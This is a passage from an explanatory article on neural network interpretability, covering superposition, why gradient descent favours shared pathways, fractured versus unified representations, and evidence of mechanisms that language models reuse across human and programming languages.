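| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The network correctly recovers two neighbouring features when both are active. But when features 1 and 3 are active, it misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. A better readout could not fix this, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so the two activations are the same as when feature 2 alone is active at 0.62 strength.

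The loss of 0.31 in the single-feature case is easier to repair. In Elhage and colleagues' trained networks, the directions were longer than 1, which compensated for the negative bias. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a single active feature would give a reading of 1.

In one of the pentagon experiments, each feature was present 5% of the time. At that rate, only about 1% of inputs contain exactly two features, two steps apart on the pentagon. If each feature were present half the time, 81% of inputs would contain at least two features, and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

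A program with five variables has no such failures. Setting `f1` and `f3` to 1 leaves `f2` at 0, however often the combination occurs, but the program needs five memory locations instead of two. Separate variables, like those in Tracr's compiled networks, are also easier to remove. In the pentagon, erasing the direction of feature 2 also reduces the readings for features 1 and 4, from 1 to 0.90 and from 1 to 0.35 respectively.

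Larger networks with equally important features produced triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, often in separate subspaces at right angles to each other. Features then interfere only with others in their own small group. Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be partly specific to the toy model.

### How many features fit

A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many neurons are needed to recover each of m features to within an error ε, using a weighted sum of the neurons, when at most k features are present at once. About k² log m neurons are enough if the features have random directions, because when every pair overlaps by less than ε/k, k active features together disturb any reading by less than ε. No arrangement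 can do much better, because every arrangement needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) neurons.

The number of neurons needed therefore grows slowly with the total number of features, but much faster with the number active at once. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log m, while going from 10 active features to 20 quadruples k². A non-linear decoder could work with about k log(m/k) neurons, but the next layer of a network begins with weighted sums, so the linear limit is more relevant. Garg and colleagues also show that the directions storing the features can overlap strongly, as long as each is nearly at right angles to the vectors that read out the other features. The unbinding vector (1, −0.75) in the tensor product example worked for the same reason.

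### Computing with features in superposition

A network must also compute with the features it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of computing the AND of every pair of m on-or-off features. The earlier neuron for black circles and white triangles needed ANDs like these as inputs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 only if both features are on. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

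Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active only if at least two features in its subset are on. The test for whether "French" and "plural" are both on is the average output of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Suppose there are ten such neurons, and one of them is also connected to "question". If only French and plural are on, all ten output 1 and the average is 1. If only French and question are on, the neuron connected to all three features outputs 1 and the other nine output 0, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0.

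The construction works because triples of features share far fewer neurons than pairs do. With d neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability p = log² m/√d, a pair shares about p²d = log⁴ m neurons. A triple shares only about p³d, which is a fraction p of that number, and p shrinks as the network widens. If at most s features are on at once, the error is on the order of s² log² m/√d when one feature of the pair is on, and s³ log⁴ m/d when neither is. The proofs therefore require sparse features, and the general version requires s to be at most about d^(1/3), or roughly ten active features for a thousand neurons.

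The paper's abstract gives about m^(2/3) neurons when the input features are themselves in superposition, and a theorem in the body lowers this to about √m for a single layer. Computing m gates per layer through many layers takes about m^(2/3) · s² neurons, because every second layer has to correct errors that would otherwise grow from layer to layer. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with about 500 billion neurons if each pair of features had its own. These figures leave out powers of log m, which can be large. The simplest proof contains the factor log⁸ m, which exceeds a billion when m is one million. The results show how the number of neurons grows, but they don't give the size of a practical network.

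Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear probe can read the AND of any two features from a wide enough layer with random weights. A probe might therefore find "French and plural" in a network that doesn't use the combination.

### The lower bound

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for a related task, in which the network must compute a chosen, ordered list of m′ ANDs. Each list requires different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all the possible lists, on the order of m′ log m′. A layer of n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). The bound holds even if no more than two input features are on at once and the network may get some inputs wrong. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network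 that needs only about √m′ · log m′ neurons, which is close to the lower bound.

The lower bound still allows √m neurons to be enough for all m(m − 1)/2 pairs, because computing every pair is a single fixed task and the weights don't have to record which pairs were chosen. That choice is in the vectors that read out particular pairs, which the neuron count doesn't include. The lower bound applies once a network has to pass a chosen set of results to its next layer in compressed form.

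The bound on parameters applies to any system configured by its parameters, not just neural networks. A program that lists m′ chosen pairs also needs about m′ log m′ bits to specify them. Superposition thus saves neurons but can't shorten the task's description. With superposition, n neurons can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with n, but they can compute at most about n²/log n of them.

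The size of Adler and Shavit's construction rises steeply with the number of active features. For v active inputs, it grows by a factor of about v · 2ᵛ · log m, and 2ᵛ alone is 1,024 for ten inputs. The construction's main technique sends the two inputs of each AND to the same small group of neurons. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found this technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way, which is evidence that training can produce it.

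### Superposition and the size of language models

As language models grow, their prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that superposition helps explain the curve. They used a version of the toy network in which some features are more common than others, and they controlled the amount of superposition by changing how training adjusts the lengths of the feature directions. With little superposition, the loss came mostly from features the network ignored, so it depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because when many vectors share m dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/m.

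The researchers also examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or word fragment) as a feature and used the rows of the model's final weight matrix as the feature directions. The squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as 1/m. After subtracting the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they found that the rest fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

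This is better evidence about the output layer than about the layers before it. A model with more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions cannot give every token a direction at right angles to all the others, so some must overlap. Features in earlier layers might be organized differently. The exponent is not decisive either, because Liu and colleagues cite another theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/width for a different reason, though mainly for networks with more parameters than necessary. Their own explanation assumes that the part of the loss due to processing in the layers falls at a similar rate, but they did not measure that part separately.

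It is also uncertain whether features inside real models are sparse enough. Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether even a significant fraction of them are. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, though, they found weak support for error correction, because slightly changing the activations hardly affected the output.

### Interference that helps

Unlike the toy model's features, words do not occur independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. When features are correlated, the overlap between their directions can improve the reconstruction. "Christmas" is more likely to appear in a passage that contains "December", so a positive contribution from one to the other is often correct.

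In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months in which they tend to appear. Related words also formed clusters under strong compression, at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small. Researchers had already seen both patterns in language models, but the standard account of superposition, in which directions spread out to limit their overlap, did not explain them.

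This result makes sharing space harder to distinguish from sharing knowledge. The shared dimensions in Prieto and colleagues' networks also encode which words go together, whereas features in the pentagon share dimensions without carrying any information about each other. However, Prieto and colleagues' networks only reconstruct word lists, so they don't need to keep "December" and "Christmas" apart for later computation, as a language model often must.

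### Features that form curves

Some quantities don't fit a single direction at all. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. A program would count the characters and use a branch:

```
if count + len(next_word) > width:
    print(newline)
```

The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute all three quantities. The researchers averaged the activations at each value of the current count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ablating those dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where a line break came next. When they replaced the activations for one count with the average for another, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

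A straight line would need either a very large range of values or very little distance between neighbouring counts, and 150 separate dimensions would be wasteful. The curve is a compromise, and its overlaps resemble those of the pentagon. Nearby counts have similar directions, more distant ones point partly in opposite directions, and even more distant ones overlap positively again. The overlap between neighbours is an error that the ReLU has to remove in the pentagon, but it is mostly useful on this curve because a line of 42 characters is almost the same as a line of 43.

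The model compares the character count with the line width geometrically. An attention head rotates the curve for the count until it lines up with a similar curve for the width, offset by a few characters. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the model, this number and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. In effect, the model carries out the program's `if` by checking which side of the boundary a point is on. Gurnee and colleagues tested a simple version of this boundary on real text, and it scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

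In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours. Gradually moving the activations from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, for example, changed the model's output smoothly. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the theory of linear features from single directions to features with several dimensions.

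These curves make it harder to say how much superposition a model contains. The 150 character counts could be 150 features sharing six dimensions, or a single feature that needs six. Bhalla and colleagues define features in the second way. Each feature may occupy a curved surface within its own subspace, and superposition occurs only when the dimensions of all these subspaces add up to more than the model has. They present this as a working model and do not claim that real networks satisfy it. Under their definition, the curve for the character count is not superposition by itself, even though the directions for different counts overlap.

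## Training experiments: when networks share machinery and when they split it

A network with spare capacity could learn one antonym mechanism for all languages or a separate copy for each, and both would fit the training data equally well. Which one it learns can depend on the course of training, because some solutions grow faster than others. In several small networks that researchers have analysed mathematically, the shared solution grows faster. But networks trained to draw a single picture seem to split machinery they could have shared.

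### Why shared pathways grow faster

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. Suppose four input-output pairs all need an output of 1. The network can produce it through a shared pathway, which all four pairs use, or through dedicated pathways, one for each pair. Each pathway consists of two equal weights in a row, so a pathway with weights w adds w² to the output. If r is the error that remains, the weights grow at these rates:

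shared: dw/dt = 4 · r · w

dedicated: dw/dt = r · w

The factor of 4 appears because each of the four pairs adds its own correction to the shared weights. The factor w appears because changing one weight has little effect while the other weight in its pathway is small, so the weights grow faster as they get larger. Early in training, when r is close to 1, the shared weights grow as exp(4t) and the dedicated weights as exp(t), so the ratio of shared to dedicated weights grows as exp(3t).

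If all the weights start at 0.01, the shared pathway ends up producing 99.9% of each output. This leaves no error for the dedicated pathways to correct, so they stop growing. If the weights start at 0.5, the dedicated pathways have less growing to do before the error is gone, and they end up producing 32% of each output.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen worked this out for larger networks in *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022). They used gated deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies and adds, while gates switch parts of the network fully on or off for each input. They set the gates in advance, much as a programmer writes conditions, but the weights behind the gates may be shared or separate.

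Their main example is a routing task. A network receives an item from one of M sources and must list its properties on one of M outputs, which makes M² possible routes. Each source has its own input weights, each output has its own output weights, and hidden weights connect the two. If P routes pass through the same hidden weights, the weights grow as follows:

τ dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) · B₁B₂ · (S − B₂B₁²D)

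τ dB₂/dt = (P / M²) · B₁² · (S − B₂B₁²D)

B₁ is the strength of the input and output weights, B₂ is the strength of the hidden weights, and τ sets the time scale. S measures how strongly the inputs predict the outputs, and D measures how much the inputs vary. The bracketed term is the remaining error, like r above. Each independent pattern in the data has its own pair of equations.

P appears in both equations, so sharing the hidden weights speeds up learning in every layer. With ten sources, ten outputs and equal, very small starting strengths, the equations imply that a fully shared network (P = 100) learns about 24 times as fast as one with separate hidden weights for every route (P = 1). When a network contains both kinds of pathway, the ones that share the most come to dominate the solution. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race.

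### Routes the network never practised

In one experiment with seven sources and seven outputs, the researchers trained each source with only four outputs, or 28 of the 49 routes. The network also produced the right properties on the 21 untrained routes. An item caused the same hidden activations whichever source it came from, so the network could handle a new route by combining an input stage and an output stage already trained on other routes. The program with one `antonym` function and a dictionary for each language saves work in the same way.

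The shared solution dominates only if training covers enough routes. In a network with ten sources, it did so reliably once training covered about 40% of them. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with real images. For small photographs, they combined 40 rotations of the inputs with 40 rearrangements of the outputs, which gave 1,600 tasks. For handwritten digits, they used 100 of each, which gave 10,000.

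The size of the starting weights mattered as much as it does in the four-pair example. Networks learned the trained routes perfectly whatever the size of their starting weights, but only those that started with small weights could handle the untrained routes. Large random weights provide enough varied features to fit the data, so training barely changes the weights, and each source keeps its own hidden representation.

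The task favoured sharing because every route required the same mapping and the experimenters supplied the correct gates, even for untrained routes. The results explain why gradient descent shares machinery when the task allows it, but they don't show that a network would find the right gates by itself.

### Sharing without modules

A ReLU network has to learn its own gates, because each neuron's weights determine when it is on. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied what gates such networks learn by constructing gated linear networks that behaved like the ReLU networks throughout training. The pathways in each gated network then showed which groups of neurons worked together in the corresponding ReLU network.

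The input named an item and one of three contexts, and the network had to list the item's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. A programmer would probably write the common properties once and add a branch for each context. The network also learned the common part once, in a group of neurons that were always on. But the remaining neurons formed three groups, each active in two of the three contexts, so no neuron was specific to one context.

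Such groups can still produce a property in a single context, because their outputs cancel in the other contexts. In this simplified example, which leaves out the common group, the property should appear only in context 1.

| Group | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in contexts 1 and 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | off |
| Active in contexts 1 and 3 | +0.5 | off | +0.5 |
| Active in contexts 2 and 3 | off | −0.5 | −0.5 |
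| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the last group would make the property appear at half strength in contexts 2 and 3, where it doesn't belong. No group is dedicated to a single context, even though the task divides neatly into contexts.

The race explains this arrangement, since a gated network with one group per context could do the task but learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network's progress. When Jarvis and colleagues tested three, four and five contexts, each group was active in all but one context. Adding a second hidden layer led to much the same grouping, but the gated and ReLU networks matched less closely, and the match varied from run to run. The researchers note that the method is useful only when a few pathways are enough to describe a network.

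The solution a network learns fastest isn't always the simplest. In another experiment, a straight boundary could separate the two classes, but the network learned a bent one whenever that was faster to learn.

### An optimizer without the race

Whether a network shares machinery or splits it also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Under plain gradient descent, a direction with four times the gradient changes four times as fast. Muon, a recent optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its independent directions change by about the same amount. This speeds up training but removes the advantage that shared structure gets from its larger gradient.

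Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, repeated the routing task with seven sources and trained each with only two outputs, or 14 of the 49 routes. Gradient descent found a solution that also worked on the other 35. A simplified version of Muon learned the 14 routes perfectly but failed on the rest. After gradient descent, the hidden weights had about four significant directions, as many as there were items. With the simplified Muon, they had many more, which suggests it memorized each route separately.

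In one experiment, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. A network trained by gradient descent could then count in steps of −2, which were not in its training, almost as well as in steps of 2, but one trained with the full version of Muon could not.

Learning the strongest pattern first also has risks. The researchers took pictures of handwritten digits and added a pixel that gave away the answer. Gradient descent learned to recognize the digits themselves better than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright.

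Dragutinović and colleagues did not test large models. They point out that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain gradient descent, because it becomes unstable. Developers mostly use the optimizers Adam or Muon instead. The mathematical case for sharing is about plain gradient descent, so it may not carry over to large language models.

### The cost of doing two tasks at once

Shared machinery speeds up learning, but it can prevent a network from doing two tasks at once. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) attributes this finding to Musslick, Cohen and colleagues, and notes that the best balance depends on the demands of the environment.

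A network might read a number from a left or right screen and either say it or type it. In the shared design, one hidden unit adds the signals from both screens, and both outputs read that unit. If only the left screen shows a number, such as 3, the network can say or type it. If the right screen shows 5 at the same time, the hidden unit holds 8, and the network can neither say 3 nor type 5. Separate hidden units for left-to-voice and right-to-keyboard would solve the problem, but practice at one task would then not improve the other. With M screens and M outputs, a single shared unit handles one route from screen to output at a time. Dedicated units could handle M routes at once, but the network would have to learn all M² of them separately.

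This conflict doesn't arise in a program that calls one function twice, because each call stores its values in its own memory. Transformers partly do the same by keeping separate activations for each position, which lets the same weights process many words at once. Two tasks can still interfere when they need the same directions at the same position.

Training can push a network towards sharing machinery between tasks or splitting it. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) describes networks that started with highly shared representations and spent between 0% and 90% of their training doing several tasks at once. Networks that spent more of their training this way learned more slowly, and their representations of different tasks had less in common.

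### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against a general tendency for networks to share machinery. They propose that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if it has several separate mechanisms where one shared mechanism would do, such as one way of counting apples and another of counting bricks. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees in the background.

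The opposite of a fractured representation is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent things separate. Kumar and colleagues compare it to well-organized software that defines each function once, and the fractured kind to spaghetti code, full of copied passages and `if` statements for every case.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Users chose their favourites from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks that drew them, occasionally adding neurons and connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same architecture but random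 weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

Each possible input to these networks is a pixel, so the activations of each hidden neuron across all inputs also form a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetric from the early layers onward, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patches, and the skull's symmetry appears only in the output, after twelve layers.

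The researchers also ran weight sweeps, gradually changing one weight and redrawing the picture each time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. Sweeps in the trained network distorted the skull without changing any recognizable part of it. The researchers chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, but they also released the complete set.

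Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was orderly along directions that don't line up with single neurons. They looked at the main directions of variation in the activations and changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred network still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained one did not. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, and the disorder remained when they trained networks that used only ReLUs.

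The comparison is convincing for these pictures, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The networks differed in the training algorithm, whether they grew gradually and whether people guided the search. Kumar and colleagues emphasize the order of learning most. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull, so later features could build on it. They also cite an earlier experiment that used the same evolutionary algorithm but set Picbreeder images as fixed targets. It produced larger networks than the originals, which suggests that the fixed goal matters more than the algorithm.

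The skull task also differs from the routing task in ways that could explain the opposite results. In the routing task, all the routes could use the same hidden layer, and many examples of the same mapping reinforced it. The skull network has to learn from a single picture that positions x and −x should be treated alike. Aytekin's small network for x² missed the same symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many different skulls might lead a network to a unified representation, but they did not test this.

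### Does fracture make a difference?

If two networks produce the same output, their internal differences matter only when something changes. Lehman and Stanley, who had both helped propose the fracture hypothesis, tested what happens when training continues in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge when a network learns something new.

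Their simplest test used the function |x|. They built one network by hand from the two-ReLU formula for |x| and trained others from examples. Then they trained all of them on positive numbers only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and checked the networks' outputs for negative numbers. The hand-built network forgot much less than the others, provided the slope changed in small steps. Small steps didn't help the trained networks. When the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't have the symmetry of |x|, the hand-built network lost its advantage.

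The Picbreeder networks behaved similarly. After 30 rounds of training on only part of the image, for example to open and close the skull's mouth, the bred network still drew the rest of the face correctly, while the trained network's version had deteriorated. When the new target was an X painted over one side of the skull, both networks forgot a great deal. A change to shared machinery affects everything that uses it, so sharing helps only when the change is appropriate in all those places.

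Most of the target pictures came from changing a single weight in the bred network, which might have given it an unfair advantage, but Lehman and Stanley found that training mostly changed other weights. They also got similar results with two targets made by an image-editing model, although not every such target worked equally well. In a test more relevant to large networks, they added spare neurons to the bred networks, and forgetting increased with the number of neurons. They had expected this because gradient descent can use spare neurons to build new features that don't rely on the existing structure.

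Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, tried to make gradient descent produce more regular representations (*Are UFOs Real?*, 2026). They trained a second, smaller network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalized the first network for the reconstruction error. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular hidden patterns. They also trained a transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which such networks often memorize the training examples long before they can solve new ones. When both networks also used weight decay, the penalty typically cut the number of training steps needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12.

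Gradient descent can therefore find more orderly solutions when something besides the task favors them. But the faster learning is only indirect evidence about fracture, because activations can be easy to compress without coming from a single shared mechanism.

### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as an analogy for everything a language model knows, and they looked for signs of fracture in the behaviour of real models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but not the words in those positions in a sentence. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's.

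These failures are weak evidence about mechanisms. A model with a single method of adding would also get the question about chickens wrong if an earlier step passed that method the wrong numbers. Replacing words is harder than replacing numbers, because the new words may not fit the grammar of the sentence. Correct answers are no more informative. GPT-4 answered both addition questions correctly, but Kumar and colleagues accept that it may have unified its methods or just covered more cases. If the hypothesis is compatible with both failure and success, only evidence from inside the model can test it.

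As evidence of that kind, they cite a network trained on the board game Othello, which relied on many narrow rules about particular squares, and Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for numbers near 40 and 50. But overlapping rules are not necessarily fractured, since they could be the partly fitting rules that Hinton and colleagues expected. To establish fracture, researchers would have to show that several rules do the same job and that improving one leaves the others unchanged.

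Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that training a model only to reduce its average error systematically produces fractured representations. A network can rearrange its internal representation without changing its outputs, as long as its later stages compensate, so reducing the error doesn't favour an orderly arrangement. Thomas offers no experiments, and the argument has a gap, because the neural race shows that gradient descent can strongly favour one of two solutions with the same error.

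*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) takes the opposite view for data made up of independent parts. With five parts that each have three possible states, a representation of every combination needs 3⁵ = 243 dimensions. If the model instead keeps its predictions about each part in a separate subspace, it needs only two dimensions per part, or ten in all. This loses information unless the parts are independent.

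The translation and antonym experiments are evidence against complete fracture in language models. If each language had unrelated machinery, averaged concepts and transplanted features would have been unlikely to work across languages. But both experiments used common words in languages with plenty of training data, and Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to be worst where data are scarce.

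## Reuse inside language models

Researchers test whether language models have something like a single `antonym` function that serves several languages by looking for internal parts that do the same job in different languages or tasks. Merely finding that the same parts are active is weaker evidence, because some parts may be active in almost every task.

### One mechanism for several languages

In Anthropic's antonym experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, features from an English prompt did the same job in French and Chinese. The researchers swapped the features for "small" early in the model, at the word itself, and the language features in the first few layers, at the end of the prompt. They replaced the antonym features with synonym features in the middle layers, also at the end of the prompt. This weakened the features for "large" but did not change the features that come before the antonym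 step. The synonym features had to reach about the same strength in all three languages before the answer changed, which would be a coincidence if each language had its own antonym mechanism.

Each language also had its own features. For example, some were active at an opening quotation mark in French text and helped activate the features for answering in French.

Three prompts about a common word can't show how much of the model works this way, so the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they listed the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If 300 features are active for the English paragraph, 300 for the French one and 200 for both, the overlap is 200/400, or 0.5. For comparison, they also measured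 the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. This suggests that larger models share more across languages, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

Models trained mostly on English might share features across languages only because they convert everything into something like English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20% to 90% of the training data, depending on the model, and one further model was trained without English.

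The researchers scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If p is the share of the feature's active texts that are in a given language, the score is

H = −Σ p · log p / log 5

summed over the five languages. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In every mixture, the scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, so sharing does not depend on English.

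The evidence from Harrasse and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the shared middle layers are a property of the architecture. All the training data described much the same world in several languages, and their four-layer models did not have the pattern. Sharing was also incomplete, as the circuits for determiners (words such as "the" and "a") remained largely specific to one language. A high score shows only that a feature is active in many languages, whereas the exchanges in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that features have the same effect in each.

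### Hiding the description of a program

Programming tasks allow a stricter test because a computer can run the model's answer and check it. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models represent what a program computes separately from its programming language and its implementation strategy, which was either iteration (a loop) or recursion (a function that calls itself).

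Each prompt began with a description of a programming task, such as writing a Java function that returns the sum of a number's digits, and ended with the same formatting instruction. As a transformer processes a prompt, each attention head saves two lists of numbers for each position, the keys and values, which later positions use. The researchers let the model process the whole prompt and then blocked its attention to the description. When writing the program, the model could use only whatever task information was already stored in the formatting instruction's keys and values.

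Christensen and colleagues tried this on 26 models with 31 tasks in 10 programming languages, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all its tests. The models that were best at programming still solved many of the tasks. The researchers compare what these models store at the formatting instruction to a compiled program. The amount a model can store there is limited. When they added more requirements to a prompt for Google's Gemma-4-31B, the model needed a longer formatting instruction to store them all. It stored some kinds of requirements less reliably, mainly those that mattered less to the computation.

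### Adding a function to a programming language

If the model represents "digit product" once for all programming languages, its stored state should be close to a sum:

Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Here Z is the set of keys and values at the formatting instruction, f is the function, λ the programming language and s the strategy. Z₀ is the part common to all tasks. The formula resembles the sum of concept and language in the translation experiments. It implies that changing the function changes the state by the same amount in every language:

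Z(f*, λ, s) − Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z_F(f*) − Z_F(f)

Suppose one number in Z is found by adding 10 for the common part, 1 for digit sum or 4 for digit product, and 20 for Java or 30 for Rust. In Java, the number is 31 for digit sum and 34 for digit product, a difference of 3. In Rust, it is 41 for digit sum, and adding the same 3 gives 44, the value for digit product. If the model represented every function in every language separately, the Rust value for digit product could be anything, and the difference in Java would not help predict it.

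Christensen and colleagues estimated such differences from several languages, excluding the one in which they planned to use them. They then ran three tests, shown here with digit product in Java as the goal.

| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the researchers add to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Digit sum in Java | The change from sum to product |
| Installation | Java, but no function | The change from no function to product |
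| Composition | Neither a function nor a language | One change for the product and another for Java |

The researchers used the three transformers that had done best without the description (two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B) and RWKV-7, a recurrent network that carries all its information forward in a fixed-size state. They ran 36 trials of each test, or 72 when the test involved the strategy, and never used Python as the target because the models write it by default. In all four models, changes estimated from other languages generally had most of the effect of changes estimated from the target language itself. Composing a function and a language also worked well, but success was much less common when the researchers added a strategy as a third component.

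The same changes did not work in Pythia-6.9b, a model with little training on code, so whether the method produces correct programs probably depends on the model. The failure is weaker evidence about how Pythia represents functions, because a model that is bad at programming could fail these tests whatever its representations.

The test functions were all similar, computing the sum of the digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and the number of even digits. The results show that the models can exchange one digit computation for another, which might be easier than exchanging a digit sum for a graph search. The researchers also used identical wording in the prompts they compared. When they varied it, the exchanges still mostly worked, but less often.

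In another model, Mistral-Small-3.2, changes at the formatting instruction largely failed. Christensen and colleagues suggest that such a model may keep the same kind of representation elsewhere, perhaps at the description or in the code it has already written. That is possible, but it makes the general hypothesis hard to refute, because researchers can count a success as evidence for shared representations and attribute a failure to looking in the wrong place.

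### Where the sum breaks down

The additive formula fits functions and languages better than strategies. In one case, Christensen and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B for a Java program and added the change for iteration, which they had estimated from Haskell. Haskell programmers usually process lists with operations that combine all the elements, rather than loops. Gemma wrote valid Java, but the program used a similar list operation and differed from the one Gemma wrote when asked directly for iteration in Java. The change for iteration was therefore partly specific to Haskell. The researchers account for this with a correction term that depends on both strategy and language, so the two are not fully independent.

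Another experiment tested whether a modification of one function could apply to another. The researchers subtracted Gemma's state for "sum of the digits" from its state for "square of the sum of the digits", and added the difference to its states for the product and the maximum. At medium strengths, the model wrote programs for the square of the product and the square of the maximum. In a larger test with four kinds of modification and 160 cases per model, success ranged from 48 cases in Gemma-4-31B to 111 in RWKV-7. Random changes never produced the target program. Of RWKV-7's 49 failures, 48 contained a visible attempt at the modification.

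When the researchers moved Gemma's state gradually from one function to another, the programs it wrote switched abruptly between the two. Close to the switch, the model often wrote programs that did not work. A steep soft gate would behave similarly. The model also chose its single most likely token at each step, so a gradual change inside it could still look like a sudden switch in the finished program.

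### Learning an algorithm in one language

Christensen and colleagues also tested whether a model can take an algorithm from one example and write it in another language. They showed the model a single program, such as one that computes the largest digit minus the smallest. They copied the model's state at the instruction after the program into a prompt with no example, and only then named the target language. Across the four models, 93% to 100% of these transfers produced a correct program. They had first excluded cases in which the model failed once it could no longer see the example, which were common for some algorithms. Qwen passed this initial test in only 13 of 90 cases for the hardest algorithm, and the transfer succeeded in all 13.

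The transformers did not simply store a copy of the example. Gemma-4-31B repeated the example exactly in 39 of 40 trials when the example was visible. When the researchers blocked its attention to the example, the model wrote a correct program in 31 of 40 trials and never repeated the original. RWKV-7, by contrast, repeated the example exactly in 35 of 40 trials even when the researchers had transferred only its state.

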